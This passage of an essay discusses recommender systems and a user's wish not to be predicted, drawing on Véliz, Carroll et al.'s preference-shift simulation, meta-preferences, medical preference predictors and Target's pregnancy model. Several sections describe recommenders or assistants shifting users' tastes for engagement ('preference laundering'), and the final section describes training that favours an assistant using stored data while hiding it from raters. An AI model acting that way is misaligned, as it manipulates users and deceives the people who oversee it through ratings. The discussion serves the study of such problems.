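In Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, Véliz argues much more generally that when forecasts of people become more accurate, it is because somebody is determining what those people will do. For instance, you can easily predict where a person will be tomorrow if you put them in jail. She doesn't object to forecasts about things, since a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. In *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she says that she checks her weather app every day, but that it would be a tragedy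 to know exactly where you will be in a year, because your destiny would be sealed.

Véliz's argument goes too far. A friend who learns that Marit can't stand the saxophone can better predict which songs she will skip, without making her skip any. People also make themselves predictable by keeping promises, and a parent who collects a child from school at three every day is still free. The argument is much more convincing when the forecaster also decides what happens, as an employer or a court does.

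A music app has far less power over anyone's future. Still, if it guesses that Marit is sad and plays sad songs, she may end up sadder, and the guess will be right partly because the app acted on it. Pennington (2022), in *in case of ai vs free will*, quotes Véliz's wish for a society that "allows and stimulates actions that defy the odds". Véliz would presumably want the company to honour Marit's request, and would think an evening less shaped by the app's predictions was well worth fifteen more skips.

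### Making people easier to predict

Ashton and Franklin cite *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for the point that a recommender can gain accuracy by making its users more predictable. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. If engineers reward a program for the engagement it produces over a long period, training will favour any sequence of recommendations that leads users towards more profitable tastes.

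Russell is also one of the researchers behind a simulation of this process, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe. Each simulated user's taste is a point on a circle, and so is each item. Engagement is highest when the two points coincide and lowest when they are opposite. Users choose partly at random, with better odds for items they like:

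chance of choosing a kind of item ∝ (its share of the list) × e^(β × engagement)

The number β measures how consistently a user picks their favourites. Suppose half the songs in a list are worth 1 to a listener and the other half are worth 0. She picks a good song 73% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 4. Her average engagement rises from 0.73 to 0.98, although she likes the good songs no more than before. A forecast that she will pick a good song is also right 98% of the time, up from 73%.

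In the simulation, β peaks at 4 in one part of the circle and at 1 in another. Users start nearer the lower peak. After each list, their tastes shift slightly, usually towards whatever would make them happier with the lists they now expect. Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise engagement at each step and another to maximise it over the whole sequence. The long-term recommender moved users well away from their original tastes and gathered them in one region. The short-term one did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, users drifted the other way.

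Carroll and colleagues don't say directly which changes are unwelcome. Instead they choose some tastes that they regard as safe, and flag a recommender for further investigation if its users end up far from them. They try two versions of "safe". One is the tastes a user started with. The other is the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender at all. They define the departure as

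departure = Σ (engagement with each chosen item under the user's current tastes − engagement with the same item under the safe tastes)

The table gives users' total engagement with what they chose, judged by each set of tastes. For the last row, the researchers also rewarded the long-term recommender for choices that suited the two safe sets.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
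|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, adjusted | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its users' original selves would have gained nothing from the items they chose. Its departure from their original tastes is 7.49 − (−0.08), or 7.57, about twice that of the short-term recommender. The adjustment removed the problem but reduced engagement by about 30%. The adjustment may have gone too far, since the items now suited people's original tastes better than their current ones. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

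The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often. The researchers set it up so that a recommender would gain by changing its users' preferences, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence real recommenders have. If something similar happened to Marit, her extra skips would be poor evidence against her request. Months of mood guessing might have given her a taste for the songs it selected, and the company would be citing a preference it had created.

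Assistants could have the same effect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which an assistant gradually shifts what users want towards what suits its own objectives, then appears merely to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, again measured against a baseline. It adds that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of life. For example, a teenager's taste in music may change completely in a year without anyone having done anything wrong.

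### Welcome and unwelcome changes

Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning of Carroll and colleagues promising, but think that no baseline can do the job. Imagine that a music app moves two listeners from ballads to jazz. One has wanted to get into jazz for years, while the other was happy to be someone who sings along to ballads. If their tastes and choices were the same throughout, the departure is the same for both. Ashton and Franklin argue that only the listeners' meta-preferences can separate the welcome change from the unwelcome one. They sort the possibilities like this:

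| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A listener who hates opera but wishes she liked it might welcome an app that slowly helped her enjoy it. Ashton and Franklin point out that it would also be bad to deny people a change they want. A recommender that penalised every departure from a baseline could do that by leaving her stuck with her hatred of opera.

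Meta-preferences are also steadier than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change that wish too. But Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change the meta-preferences first and then the preferences, with the user's full approval. A user's approval can also depend on when the system asks. The ballad lover may disapprove of the change beforehand and be delighted with it two years later. If the app asks first, as Ashton and Franklin suggest, it hasn't yet influenced what listeners think of the change, but they also know the least about jazz at that point.

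On this account, Marit's request shows that she disapproves of the guessing, but not whether she minds liking sad piano music. If she is glad to like it, the app can keep playing it as long as it doesn't choose the music by guessing how she feels.

### What friends and doctors know about us

People don't usually object when a friend predicts them well. Brown imagines a mother whose son wants to be an oncologist, and who asks how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. She can ask such a useful question because she has a good idea of the answer. Recommenders can sometimes help in a similar way. Brown tells the story of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". If House had turned such guesses off, she might have taken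 longer to find out. (Brown adds that people can misread these hints, for instance if an app is really going by the neighbourhood they live in.)

In medicine, refusing prediction can do much more harm. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital cannot decide for themselves when an important decision comes up. Somebody then has to guess what they would want. In studies with hypothetical cases, relatives guessed wrong about a third of the time. Several researchers have therefore proposed programs that would predict a patient's wishes, either from surveys of similar people or from the patient's own e-mails and medical records. If these programs predict better than relatives do, a patient who refuses all such predictions runs a greater risk of unwanted treatment. Relatives may suffer too, because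 many feel stress and guilt about having to choose.

People may care how others arrive at an answer, even when it is right. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* sets out two views of how to respect a patient who can't speak. One requires only choosing what the patient would have chosen, while the other also requires that the prediction rest on information the patient would accept as relevant. A woman who would refuse a ventilator might still resent a doctor who inferred this from her age and postcode.

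The comparison with friends favours the music app less than it first appears to. A friend who chose records to suit Marit's mood would stop if she asked, and wouldn't count how often she got up to change the song. If the app stopped predicting what she wanted to hear, it would also do little harm, almost all of it to her. It would be different if she asked her bank to stop predicting which payments were fraudulent, since other people might have to cover the losses.

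### Objections that rest on a mistake

Marit might think that if an app knows what she will play next, she can't really be choosing it. Pennington compares this worry to the old question of whether people can be free if God already knows what they will do. Many philosophers think that being predictable is compatible with being free. A friend may be certain that Marit won't steal from a shop, but that doesn't make Marit less free. Defying a forecast doesn't prove much about freedom, because an engineer could build a lamp that reads a forecast of what it will do and does the opposite, and nobody would say the lamp had free will.

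If this is Marit's only reason, the company could explain why it is doubtful, but it should still do as she asks. An airline lets a passenger choose an aisle seat even if they are wrong about the dangers of sitting by the window. Mistaken reasons matter more when acting on them harms other people, so the bank could fairly turn down a customer who objected to fraud checks as a threat to free will.

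### When should a second thought win?

Marit's request is a second-order preference in the wider sense, while her skips are evidence of what she likes to hear. Frankfurt's account could be taken to imply that the request expresses what she really wants and the skips don't. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to this kind of reasoning in *Free Agency* (1975). A desire about a desire is still a desire, so it adds to an inner conflict without settling which desire should prevail. If the higher desire needs support from one higher still, there is no obvious place to stop. Watson looked instead to what people value, meaning what they judge to be good, which can differ from what they feel drawn to.

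Suppose Marit's brother used to make fun of ballads, so she wishes she didn't like them, though on reflection she sees nothing wrong with them. Her wish is of a higher order than her liking, but it comes from embarrassment, and the app has no good reason to put it first. Her request about moods is different if she makes it because she thinks her feelings are none of the company's business. On Watson's view, the request then has authority because it expresses something she values.

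The company can't easily tell these cases apart, because people also report ideals they don't hold. Marit may have read an article on privacy and concluded that a sensible person would mind being predicted. In that case she might turn the guessing off and miss the old selection every evening. But if she remembers the setting and could turn the guessing back on in a few seconds, the fifteen extra skips suggest that she means it, because she is putting up with worse music to keep it off.

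Stuart Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that a system start from the preferences a person's behaviour reveals and then correct them for bias. The system counts something as a bias only if the person, at some level, regards it as one, as people do when they notice a prejudice they don't want. If two levels conflict, the higher one takes precedence.

This doesn't always mean putting the more high-minded wish first. Most people would like their choice between two desserts not to depend on whether there is a third. But a polite guest may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy, and would have taken a different slice if the largest had been missing. Armstrong thinks people would approve of this exception, which means they have a third-order preference for the guest's behaviour over the second-order rule.

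Armstrong would rather weigh the levels against each other, because a wish to stop procrastinating is good only as long as it doesn't do too much harm to the imagination. But he admits that it isn't clear how such weights would work, so he assumes strict precedence. In Marit's case, suppose she loses 1 point for each extra skip, so that granting her request loses her 15 points per 100 songs. Suppose also that her wish not to have her mood guessed has a strength of 10. Under strict precedence she gets her wish, and would still get it if she lost 80 points. With a weight w on second-order preferences, she gets it only if 10w is more than 15, so w has to be above 1.5. We can't tell from her request or her skips what w should be.

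She might have a view on that herself. If she said that she would rather be guessed at than have her evenings spoiled, Armstrong's rule would put this third-order preference first. But the company would have to ask her, and Armstrong warns that a system's choice of questions can influence which higher preferences people endorse. "Would you like better music?" and "May we go on analysing your feelings?" could easily get different answers. He suggests relying on evidence the system can't influence, such as what the person did over the past year. That wouldn't help much here, because the app was choosing her music all year.

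Medical ethics offers a way to avoid the weights, at least when somebody has made an explicit request. Funer and Hempeler discuss advance directives, in which people state what treatment they want in case they later can't decide. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that it is a mistake to treat a directive only as evidence of what the patient would choose. Writing one is an act, much like giving or refusing consent, and it has a moral force that a prediction lacks, however accurate.

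If Marit's request is an act of this kind, her skips can't override it. They are still evidence of what she enjoys, and the company could tell her about them and remind her where the setting is, but only she can withdraw the request. Like many directives, it may be vague about cases she didn't think of. When she asked the app to stop guessing her mood, she probably didn't mean that it should ignore her hatred of the saxophone. The company might still suspect that she has changed her mind or never really meant the request. But to conclude that from her skips, it would have to work out whether she skipped because she was bored, restless or sad, which is the kind of guess she asked it to stop making.

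## How could a system learn how well a user wants to be predicted?

Marit used a setting to tell the music app what she wanted. Most people never open such a setting, and those who do may object to something it doesn't control. A company that wanted to respect their wishes would have to learn who objects, how strongly, and to what, and its usual evidence about people's tastes isn't much help.

### Three costs of being predicted

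A formula makes the problem easier to state. Let the value of a recommendation or answer to one particular user be

value = usefulness − a × capacity − b × display − c × source

Capacity is how much the system could correctly predict about the user. Display is how much of the system's knowledge its output reveals, and source is how much the output relies on data the user would rather it didn't use. All three range from 0 to 1. The numbers a, b and c measure how much the user minds each of the three. To learn how well someone wants to be predicted, a system has to learn both these numbers and the person's tastes.

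The formula is an illustration, not an established model. The drawbacks may not simply add together, since a user might mind a display only when it reveals a source they dislike. The formula also leaves out objections to how the company uses a prediction. Usefulness here means the user's considered judgment, which a click may not reveal.

Suppose the music app tracks what Marit plays late at night and uses this to choose a playlist for her, titled "For a heavy heart". She would give the songs alone 10 points. She minds the app's capacity a little (a = 1), the title more (b = 3) and the tracking somewhat (c = 2). With all three quantities at their maximum, the playlist is worth 10 − 1 − 3 − 2 = 4 points to her.

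### Why ordinary records cannot separate the costs

Companies mostly learn from logs, their records of what they showed people and what people did next. Over Marit's first year with the app, the company collects more data that she dislikes, its forecasts improve, and its playlists reveal more about her. To keep things simple, let capacity, display and source all equal m, the amount of personalization. Usefulness starts at u and grows by g × m. Then

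value = u + (g − a − b − c) × m

At best, a listener's behaviour reveals her net benefit from personalization. Three listeners could each have a net benefit of 2 points for different reasons. The first gains 8 points but loses 6 because she hates being predictable. The second also gains 8 but loses 6 because of the revealing titles. The third minds nothing and gains only 2. Their logs look the same, but the company should delete its model of the first listener, change the titles for the second and find better songs for the third.

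In real logs the three quantities are closely but not perfectly correlated, so any estimate of how much the user minds each one is very uncertain. When they do diverge, usefulness often changes too. If the company loses a data source, for instance, its playlists probably get worse.

Armstrong argues more generally in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that when people's behaviour and statements disagree, a system could conclude that either one reflects what they really want. Its conclusion depends on what it assumes about human irrationality, and more data of the same kind won't correct a wrong assumption.

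To separate the costs, the company has to change one thing at a time on purpose:

| What Marit gets | Capacity | Display | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original playlist | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The same songs with a neutral title | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| The same songs and title, chosen from moods she typed in herself | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The same songs and title, after the company has deleted its model of her | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

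Compared with the original, the changes add 3, 2 and 1 points, the exact values of b, c and a. In practice the company would see only rough signs of value, such as how long she listens, so it would need data from many evenings or many people.

Display is the easiest to vary, because Marit reacts to a title when she sees it. She can react to a change of source or a deleted model only if the company tells her about it and she believes it. But telling her "we have deleted our estimate of your mood" reveals that the company had one. Quiet experiments on her playlists can't measure how much she minds a capacity she doesn't know about, so the company has to ask her.

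### What survey answers can add

Some companies already train their systems on survey answers, as YouTube does with star ratings, but a rating covers the whole output. If Marit gives the playlist two stars, she may dislike the songs, the title or the tracking. The company could also ask a small random sample of listeners a more specific question, such as whether they would have liked the same songs better under another title. A model could then predict how the other listeners would have answered.

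People can't always explain what they like. In *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020) asked 23 employees of a software company to pick their favourites from 12 images and 12 articles and explain why. For images, 77% of the explanations included feelings, associations or curiosity, which people typically find hard to put into words. For articles, the figure was 32%. Reasons for disliking a playlist title are probably at least as hard to explain.

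Answering questions also takes effort. The participants were only moderately willing to put in effort to help an app learn their preferences faster (3.31 out of 5), and Schnabel and colleagues note that users usually skip long questionnaires and settings. They then used the kinds of reasons people had given to design a short sign-up procedure, which led to more accurate recommendations than several standard methods with similar or less effort from users. A company could probably design good questions about being predicted in the same way, starting from the reasons people give for objecting.

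Missing answers are a bigger problem in a survey about being predicted than in one about taste. The people who most dislike companies studying them are probably the least likely to answer, so a model trained on the answers would underestimate how much users object to being predicted. Offering a reward might reduce this bias, but some people would still refuse.

### Visits that outlast the impulse

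Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to learn what people value without asking them. The four researchers, all at Meta, start from the idea of an impulsive and a reflective self that Kleinberg and colleagues used, but look at when people come back instead of how long they stay. They assume that a moreish session draws people back soon, if at all, while a useful one makes them more likely to return for much longer. In their model,

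rate of visits = base rate + sum over past visits of (M × β₁ × e^(−β₁s) + U × β₂ × e^(−β₂s))

Here s is the time since a past visit. M is the average number of extra visits that its moreishness directly triggers, and U is the average number that its usefulness directly triggers. The effect of moreishness fades at rate β₁, and that of usefulness fades at the slower rate β₂.

In most of the simulations, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1. Suppose time is in days, and M and U are both 0.25. Right after the visit, moreishness adds 1 visit a day to the rate and usefulness adds 0.25. A day later, moreishness adds 0.02 and usefulness adds 0.09. Both lead to the same number of extra visits in the end, but at different times, and the method uses this difference to tell them apart.

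Agarwal and colleagues prove that a system with perfect knowledge of this process could recover a person's two sets of tastes if the two effects fade at different rates and the sessions are varied enough. They also assume that what the app shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before. Most recommenders break this assumption because they update after every visit.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated users. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the estimates of the two tastes were very poor. This could be a serious problem with real people, because a habit of opening an app on impulse may last for years, and the model deliberately leaves out long-term addiction. The method also needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A person who opened the app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce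 that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling the records of people who seem very similar.

If the method worked on real data, it would measure usefulness better, which would help people who complain that an app predicts their impulses. It would not reveal a, b or c. Marit might resent how much an app knows about her but go back every day because it has all her playlists, and the company would count her visits as evidence of lasting value.

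### How much novelty a listener chooses

Logs are more informative about how much novelty a person likes. In *How Much Novelty is Relevant?*, Zhao and Lee (2016) used about 17 million listening records from 937 users of the music site Last.fm. They gave each song a novelty score from 0 to 1, based on how often and how recently the person had played the song, its artist and its genres. They looked at the scores of the songs each person tended to choose.

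People's choices roughly followed an upside-down U, with few songs that were very familiar or very strange to them. Zhao and Lee fitted each person with a curve in which a song of novelty n gets a curiosity score proportional to

n^(p − 1) × (1 − n)^(q − 1)

where p and q describe the person. For a listener with p = 3 and q = 4, the best novelty is 0.4. A song at 0.4 scores nearly seven times as high as one at 0.8, and nearly five times as high as one at 0.1. The recommender then picks songs that score well on both relevance and curiosity. In tests on later records, its lists fitted people's appetite for novelty better, and it was also better at predicting which songs they would play.

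But the researchers had no negative feedback, so they counted every song someone played as one they liked. A listener who mostly plays what an app puts in front of her may also look less curious than she is. Nor can anyone tell from her curve whether she minds the company knowing it. A very adventurous listener might be happy for the app to predict everything she does, and someone who plays the same album every night might hate it.

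### What a choice between two answers reveals

An assistant can offer two answers to the same question and ask which the user prefers. According to the formula, the difference between their values is

difference in usefulness − b × difference in display − c × difference in source

The capacity term cancels out because both answers come from the same company, with the same knowledge of the user. However many pairs a person judges, a system can't learn from their choices how much they mind the assistant's capacity to predict them.

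*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also describes a system that learns from participants' choices between answers with and without memory. The researchers kept the 291 pairs in which a participant had found one answer much better. They used a language model to generate possible explanations for these judgments, ten judgments at a time, and then to merge the explanations into a short list. One run produced twelve features, of which three concern memory and nine cover other qualities, such as length, layout and how firmly the answer recommends something.

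The next step is logistic regression, a standard way to turn several measurements into a probability:

chance that the user prefers the answer with memory = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is a constant plus the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The features compare the two answers, apart from a few that describe the question or the pair as a whole. The researchers put all of them on a common scale, so that the weights are comparable. These are the five largest:

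| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| More headings in the answer with memory | +0.646 |
| Greater length of the answer with memory | +0.571 |
| Relevance of the stored memories to the question | +0.386 |
| Personal assumptions in proportion to the evidence | +0.323 |
| Assumptions that go beyond what the question establishes | −0.201 |

The large weights on headings and length can hide a dislike of how an answer uses memory. Suppose two answers differ only in that the one with memory has one standard deviation more headings and one standard deviation more unwarranted assumptions. If the constant is zero, z is 0.646 − 0.201 = 0.445, and the chance that the user prefers the answer with memory is 61%. With equal headings, it would be 45%. A company that trained an assistant on such choices without controlling for layout might teach it that people like unwarranted assumptions.

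The system correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of people it had not learned from. Always picking the answer without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time, and a language model that judged the pairs directly was right 58.1% of the time. The 55.0% baseline is fairly easy to beat, because people's preferences depended heavily on which model had written the answers. Based on the published figures, always picking the more popular choice for each model would have been right about 64% of the time. The system beats that by about nine points, compared with about eighteen for the 55.0% baseline.

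It also comes close to the 73.9% of clear preferences that stayed the same when ten participants judged their pairs again three days later. There could still be more to learn. If each answer has the same independent chance e of departing from the person's settled preference, two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 73.9% gives an e of about 15%, so a system that predicted everyone's settled preferences perfectly would match about 85% of their answers. This estimate is rough because it rests on 46 repeated judgments.

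None of the twelve features measures how openly an answer mentions what the assistant knows, so b is missing as well as a. The researchers warn that a predicted preference is not consent to collect or keep information. Someone may prefer the answer that uses her medical history and still wish the company didn't have that history.

Companies may be tempted to replace people with automatic judges, which are much cheaper. On these pairs, participants chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, while a language model chose it 67.2% of the time and a standard scoring model that was given the memories chose it 81.1% of the time. An assistant trained to score well with either automatic judge would use people's memories more than they want.

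### Learning to leave a fact out

Other recent work trains systems to decide when to leave personal information out. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) says the model should decide separately whether to apply or suppress each stored preference, depending on the request and who will read the answer. The scoring guide in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives up to five points for natural and useful personal touches and takes off up to five for adding many irrelevant ones. It also takes off a point if an answer should have used personal information and didn't.

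Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, come closest to the formula. Their system starts with none of the user's history. At each step it either adds one past record to the request or stops, and it may stop before adding anything. It tries to maximise

benefit of the chosen records − λ × length of the chosen records

The benefit is greater when the user's records improve the answer, and when they improve it more than similar records from other people would. λ sets how heavily length is penalized. On the two classification tasks, the method was 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method.

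The cost in this formula is computing, since longer requests take more of it to process. In principle, a company could add the user's objections to that cost. Suppose a record about Marit's late-night listening has a benefit of 0.5 and a length cost of 0.1. Liu and colleagues' system would include it. If her dislike of the source added 0.7 to the cost, the system would leave the record out. But the system couldn't learn that 0.7 from its training data, which consist of what people wrote or chose, not what they wanted a system to know.

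### Showing people the profile

A company can also show users what it has inferred about them. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a system that infers from someone's viewing that they like 1970s musicals. It could list the films behind this inference and ask whether it is right. If the person says no, the system can treat those films as exceptions. People could also disown a taste that they have but don't endorse.

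One question isn't enough, though. A woman who says no to musicals may mean that she only watched them with her father, or she may love them and wish nobody knew. If she loves them and the system takes her answer as a correction, it will stop recommending films she enjoys. The company should ask separately whether the inference is right, whether she minds the company making it, and whether she objects to the data behind it. Her answer to the second question is the most direct evidence of *a* that any of these methods provides. However, she can answer only after seeing the inference, so she may be reacting to being shown it.

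Ashton and Franklin also suggest asking for consent before a change of taste, which gives the company different information. If the music app expects its plans to move Marit from ballads to jazz, the company can learn from her answer whether she endorses the change. A single song changes very little, so the app would have to forecast the effect of months of listening before it could ask. A user who objects to the app's ability to predict her might well object to that forecast too.

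Users can also state their wishes in their own words, if the system allows it. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) and the feed tool Compass are about controlling recommenders with natural language. Marit could write "use my taste in music, but don't guess how I feel", which she couldn't convey by skipping songs. The system might treat this as a request about content and play fewer sad songs. To do what she asked, it would have to change what it infers about her, which a tool that only reorders the list can't do.

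### One person's wishes and everybody else's

Most of these methods pool data from many people, which can hide strong disagreements. If 60% of an assistant's users like it to mention what it remembers, and gain 2 points each time, while the other 40% lose 2, a mention is worth 0.4 points on average. A system with one set of weights for everybody will therefore mention things to everybody. A separate set of weights for each person would avoid this, but nobody judges enough pairs to make that reliable.

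How well a person wants to be predicted may also depend on the subject and their mood. Marit might welcome a forecast about tennis at noon but resent one about her marriage at midnight. With 20 subjects and three moods, a system would have to learn her a, b and c for 60 combinations, or 180 numbers in all. At one question a week, that would take about three and a half years.

*EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) addresses a similar problem with cameras in smart glasses. Ten people recorded their daily lives and then marked what they wanted the system to hide before an AI assistant saw the video. Three thought the shipping labels on parcels were private, while two others were happy to share unopened parcels. One person wanted to hide their legs whenever they were shaking them, which they saw as a bad habit. People also went back to mark things they had missed at first, so no questionnaire at the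 start could have covered everything.

The system combines pooled and individual data. One model describes each part of the picture without any information about the user. The system then looks up to three of the user's earlier decisions about similar things. A second model, trained on other people's decisions, uses these to score two options: hiding that part of the picture and keeping it. If the scores are close, the system asks the user and stores the answer.

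For users it had not trained on, the system's accuracy was 91.9%, averaged between things to hide and things to keep. It caught 84.4% of what people wanted to hide, which implies that it was right about more than 99% of the rest. In a separate comparison, accuracy rose from 56.6% without the user's earlier decisions to 95.8% with all of them, so predictions based only on other people's wishes were hardly better than random guesses. With only ten users, the exact figures may not hold up, but the difference is very large.

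An assistant could learn in much the same way when to mention a memory. It would still miss some cases, and the 16% of private things that the glasses left visible might include the ones people cared about most.

### Predicting a wish not to be predicted

Instead of asking users, a company could train a model to guess which of them dislike being predicted. The model would probably give high scores to people who browse privately, delete their history and ignore surveys. A user who minds only seeing the predictions displayed might welcome this, because the app could switch to neutral titles without having to ask her. But if she objects to the company's ability to predict her, the guess makes things worse, because the company has used her attempts to avoid tracking to infer her attitude to privacy and add it to its model of her.

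A request is much less intrusive, since the company has to remember only that the user made it. But detailed requests can also be revealing, such as a request to block the word "miscarriage". Wang and Zhang's system has to keep a record that a person is embarrassed about their shaking legs in order to hide them. The researchers partly remedy this by running the models on the user's side, so the company need not receive the record.

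Another remedy is to treat everyone alike until they ask for something else. If the music app leaves mood guessing off for all listeners, Marit reveals nothing by leaving it off. The company can choose this default without predicting anything about Marit, by using an anonymous survey of volunteers to estimate how many people mind having their moods guessed.

### Ask, forget or keep to broad categories

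Until a system has learned what a user wants, it can ask, delete its data on the subject, or predict only broad categories, such as "music" instead of "sad music after midnight". The best choice depends on how likely the user is to object. In this example, a detailed prediction gains 4 points if the user doesn't mind it and loses 10 if the user does. A broad prediction gains 2 points or loses 2 in the same cases. Asking loses 1 point because it annoys the user, but the system then does what the user wants. The table gives the average result.

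| Chance that the user objects | Predict in detail | Ask | Broad categories | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 90% | −8.6 | −0.6 | −1.6 | 0 |

Asking is best when the company is unsure whether a user objects. When nearly everyone objects, it is better to forget without asking. Broad categories are best when the question itself is unpleasant. If asking loses 3 points instead of 1, as a question about someone's divorce might, its score at 30% falls to −0.2, and broad categories are the best choice at 0.8. The company can often avoid an unpleasant question by asking early and in general terms. For example, "May we use your listening to guess your mood?" is harmless if every new user sees it, but alarming if it appears after someone has spent a week listening to sad piano music.

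How much a system loses by keeping less detail or less history about a user depends on the task. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort news articles into 15 categories, using six earlier articles as context. It was right 79.4% of the time when those came from the user's own history and 69.2% when they came from a random person's. The researchers then replaced the earlier articles with their category labels, such as "politics". The advantage of the user's own history over a random person's was still 86% as large, so most of it came from the general subject of the articles.

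This doesn't quite show that broad categories are enough. A model trained without any history was right 77.1% of the time, slightly more often than the model given only the user's own labels (76.7%), although the latter had not been trained on labels alone. Removing all history lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points in this task, but it would hurt an assistant far more if the assistant needed to know which camera someone owns.

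For users who were not in the training data, using their own history scored only 0.65 points better than using a similar user's, a difference that could be due to chance. A company could therefore delete Marit's history and predict her nearly as well from somebody else's, if it could still tell whom she resembles. Deletion would help if she objects to the use of her own history, but it might hardly reduce how well the company can predict her.

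Forgetting also has a practical drawback. If the system deletes her refusal along with the data, it will soon start collecting the same data or ask her again, so it has to remember that she said no, even if it remembers nothing else about the subject.

All of this assumes that the company weighs harms and benefits as its users do. In the case where 30% of users object, suppose the company earns 4 points from each person whose behaviour it predicts in detail, whether or not they mind. It loses 10 points for each person who leaves because of the prediction, but only one objector in ten leaves. Predicting everyone then earns it 4 − 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 3.7 points per user. If it asks first and leaves the objectors alone, it earns at most 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Asking would earn more only if more than four in ten objectors would otherwise leave.

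## How could one test whether a system has learned this?

A company that earns more by predicting everyone could also keep predicting without letting it show, which would cost it less than asking or forgetting. This could happen without anyone planning it. Suppose engineers train an assistant on users' ratings, and users give lower ratings when an answer shows that the assistant knows too much about them. Users can only mark down what they notice, so training would favour answers that draw on everything the assistant has stored but mention none of it. The complaints would stop, and an engineer who looked only at the ratings might conclude that the assistant had learned how well people want to be predicted.

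### Nappies next to a lawn mower

*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) describes the best-known case of this kind. In 2002, two marketers at Target, an American discount chain, asked the statistician Andrew Pole if he could work out that a customer was pregnant, "even if she didn't want us to know". Women on Target's baby-shower registry had given the company their due dates, so Pole could see how their shopping changed as the date approached. He used purchases of about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, to give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. Soon he had a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

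Target mailed baby offers to a small random sample of the women Pole had predicted were pregnant, and some reacted badly. According to an unnamed executive, the company then mixed in offers for things pregnant women would never buy, putting a lawn mower next to nappies and wine glasses next to baby clothes so that the baby offers looked random. The women then used the coupons. "As long as we don't spook her, it works," the executive told Duhigg. Target had changed only how it displayed the offers, and Pole's forecasts were as accurate as before.

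The article is more famous for another scene, in which a man complained to a store near Minneapolis that it was sending baby coupons to his school-age daughter, then later apologised after learning she was pregnant. Critics have questioned both parts of the story. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies, but refused to identify any. Eric Siegel, who ran the conference where Pole had presented the project, objects that nothing connects the daughter's coupons to Pole's model. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reports this, along with Siegel's point that a camouflaged mailer wouldn't have caught the father's eye. That point is weaker, because Duhigg doesn't make clear whether Target began camouflaging its mailers before or after the father's visit. The story has also changed in the retelling, with AI Incident Database's *Incident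 170* placing the family in Atlanta, the home of a made-up shopper in Duhigg's article.

Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, quotes a more basic doubt from the data analyst Kaiser Fung, who points out that nobody hears about the women who got baby coupons from Target and weren't pregnant. If 2% of shoppers are pregnant, and a model flags 80% of them along with 5% of everyone else, then out of 10,000 shoppers it flags 160 who are pregnant and 490 who aren't. About three in four mailers would go to the wrong women. Fung thinks Target mixed baby coupons with other offers because many of its guesses were wrong, rather than to hide how much it knew.

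The two explanations predict different mailers. A company worried about wrong guesses would include fewer lawn mower ads for the women with the highest scores, while a company hiding its knowledge would include at least as many. Duhigg doesn't report who got which mixture, so the case is poor evidence of what Target did. Any company could still use the method the executive described.

### Two users who look equally content

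Jonas, another invented user of Marit's music app, dislikes playlists with titles like "For a heavy heart" because his colleagues can see his screen. He doesn't care what the company has worked out about him, so a neutral title solves his problem. Marit objects to the company being able to forecast her moods at all, and a neutral title only hides the forecasting from her. She may then rate the app as highly as he does.

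*The Illusion of Control* describes an interview study and an online study of settings for social media feeds. People were more satisfied with their feed when it came with settings, whether or not the settings worked, and they often blamed themselves when the feed didn't do what they expected. A company could therefore raise its satisfaction scores by adding a switch labelled "Guess less about me" that does nothing.

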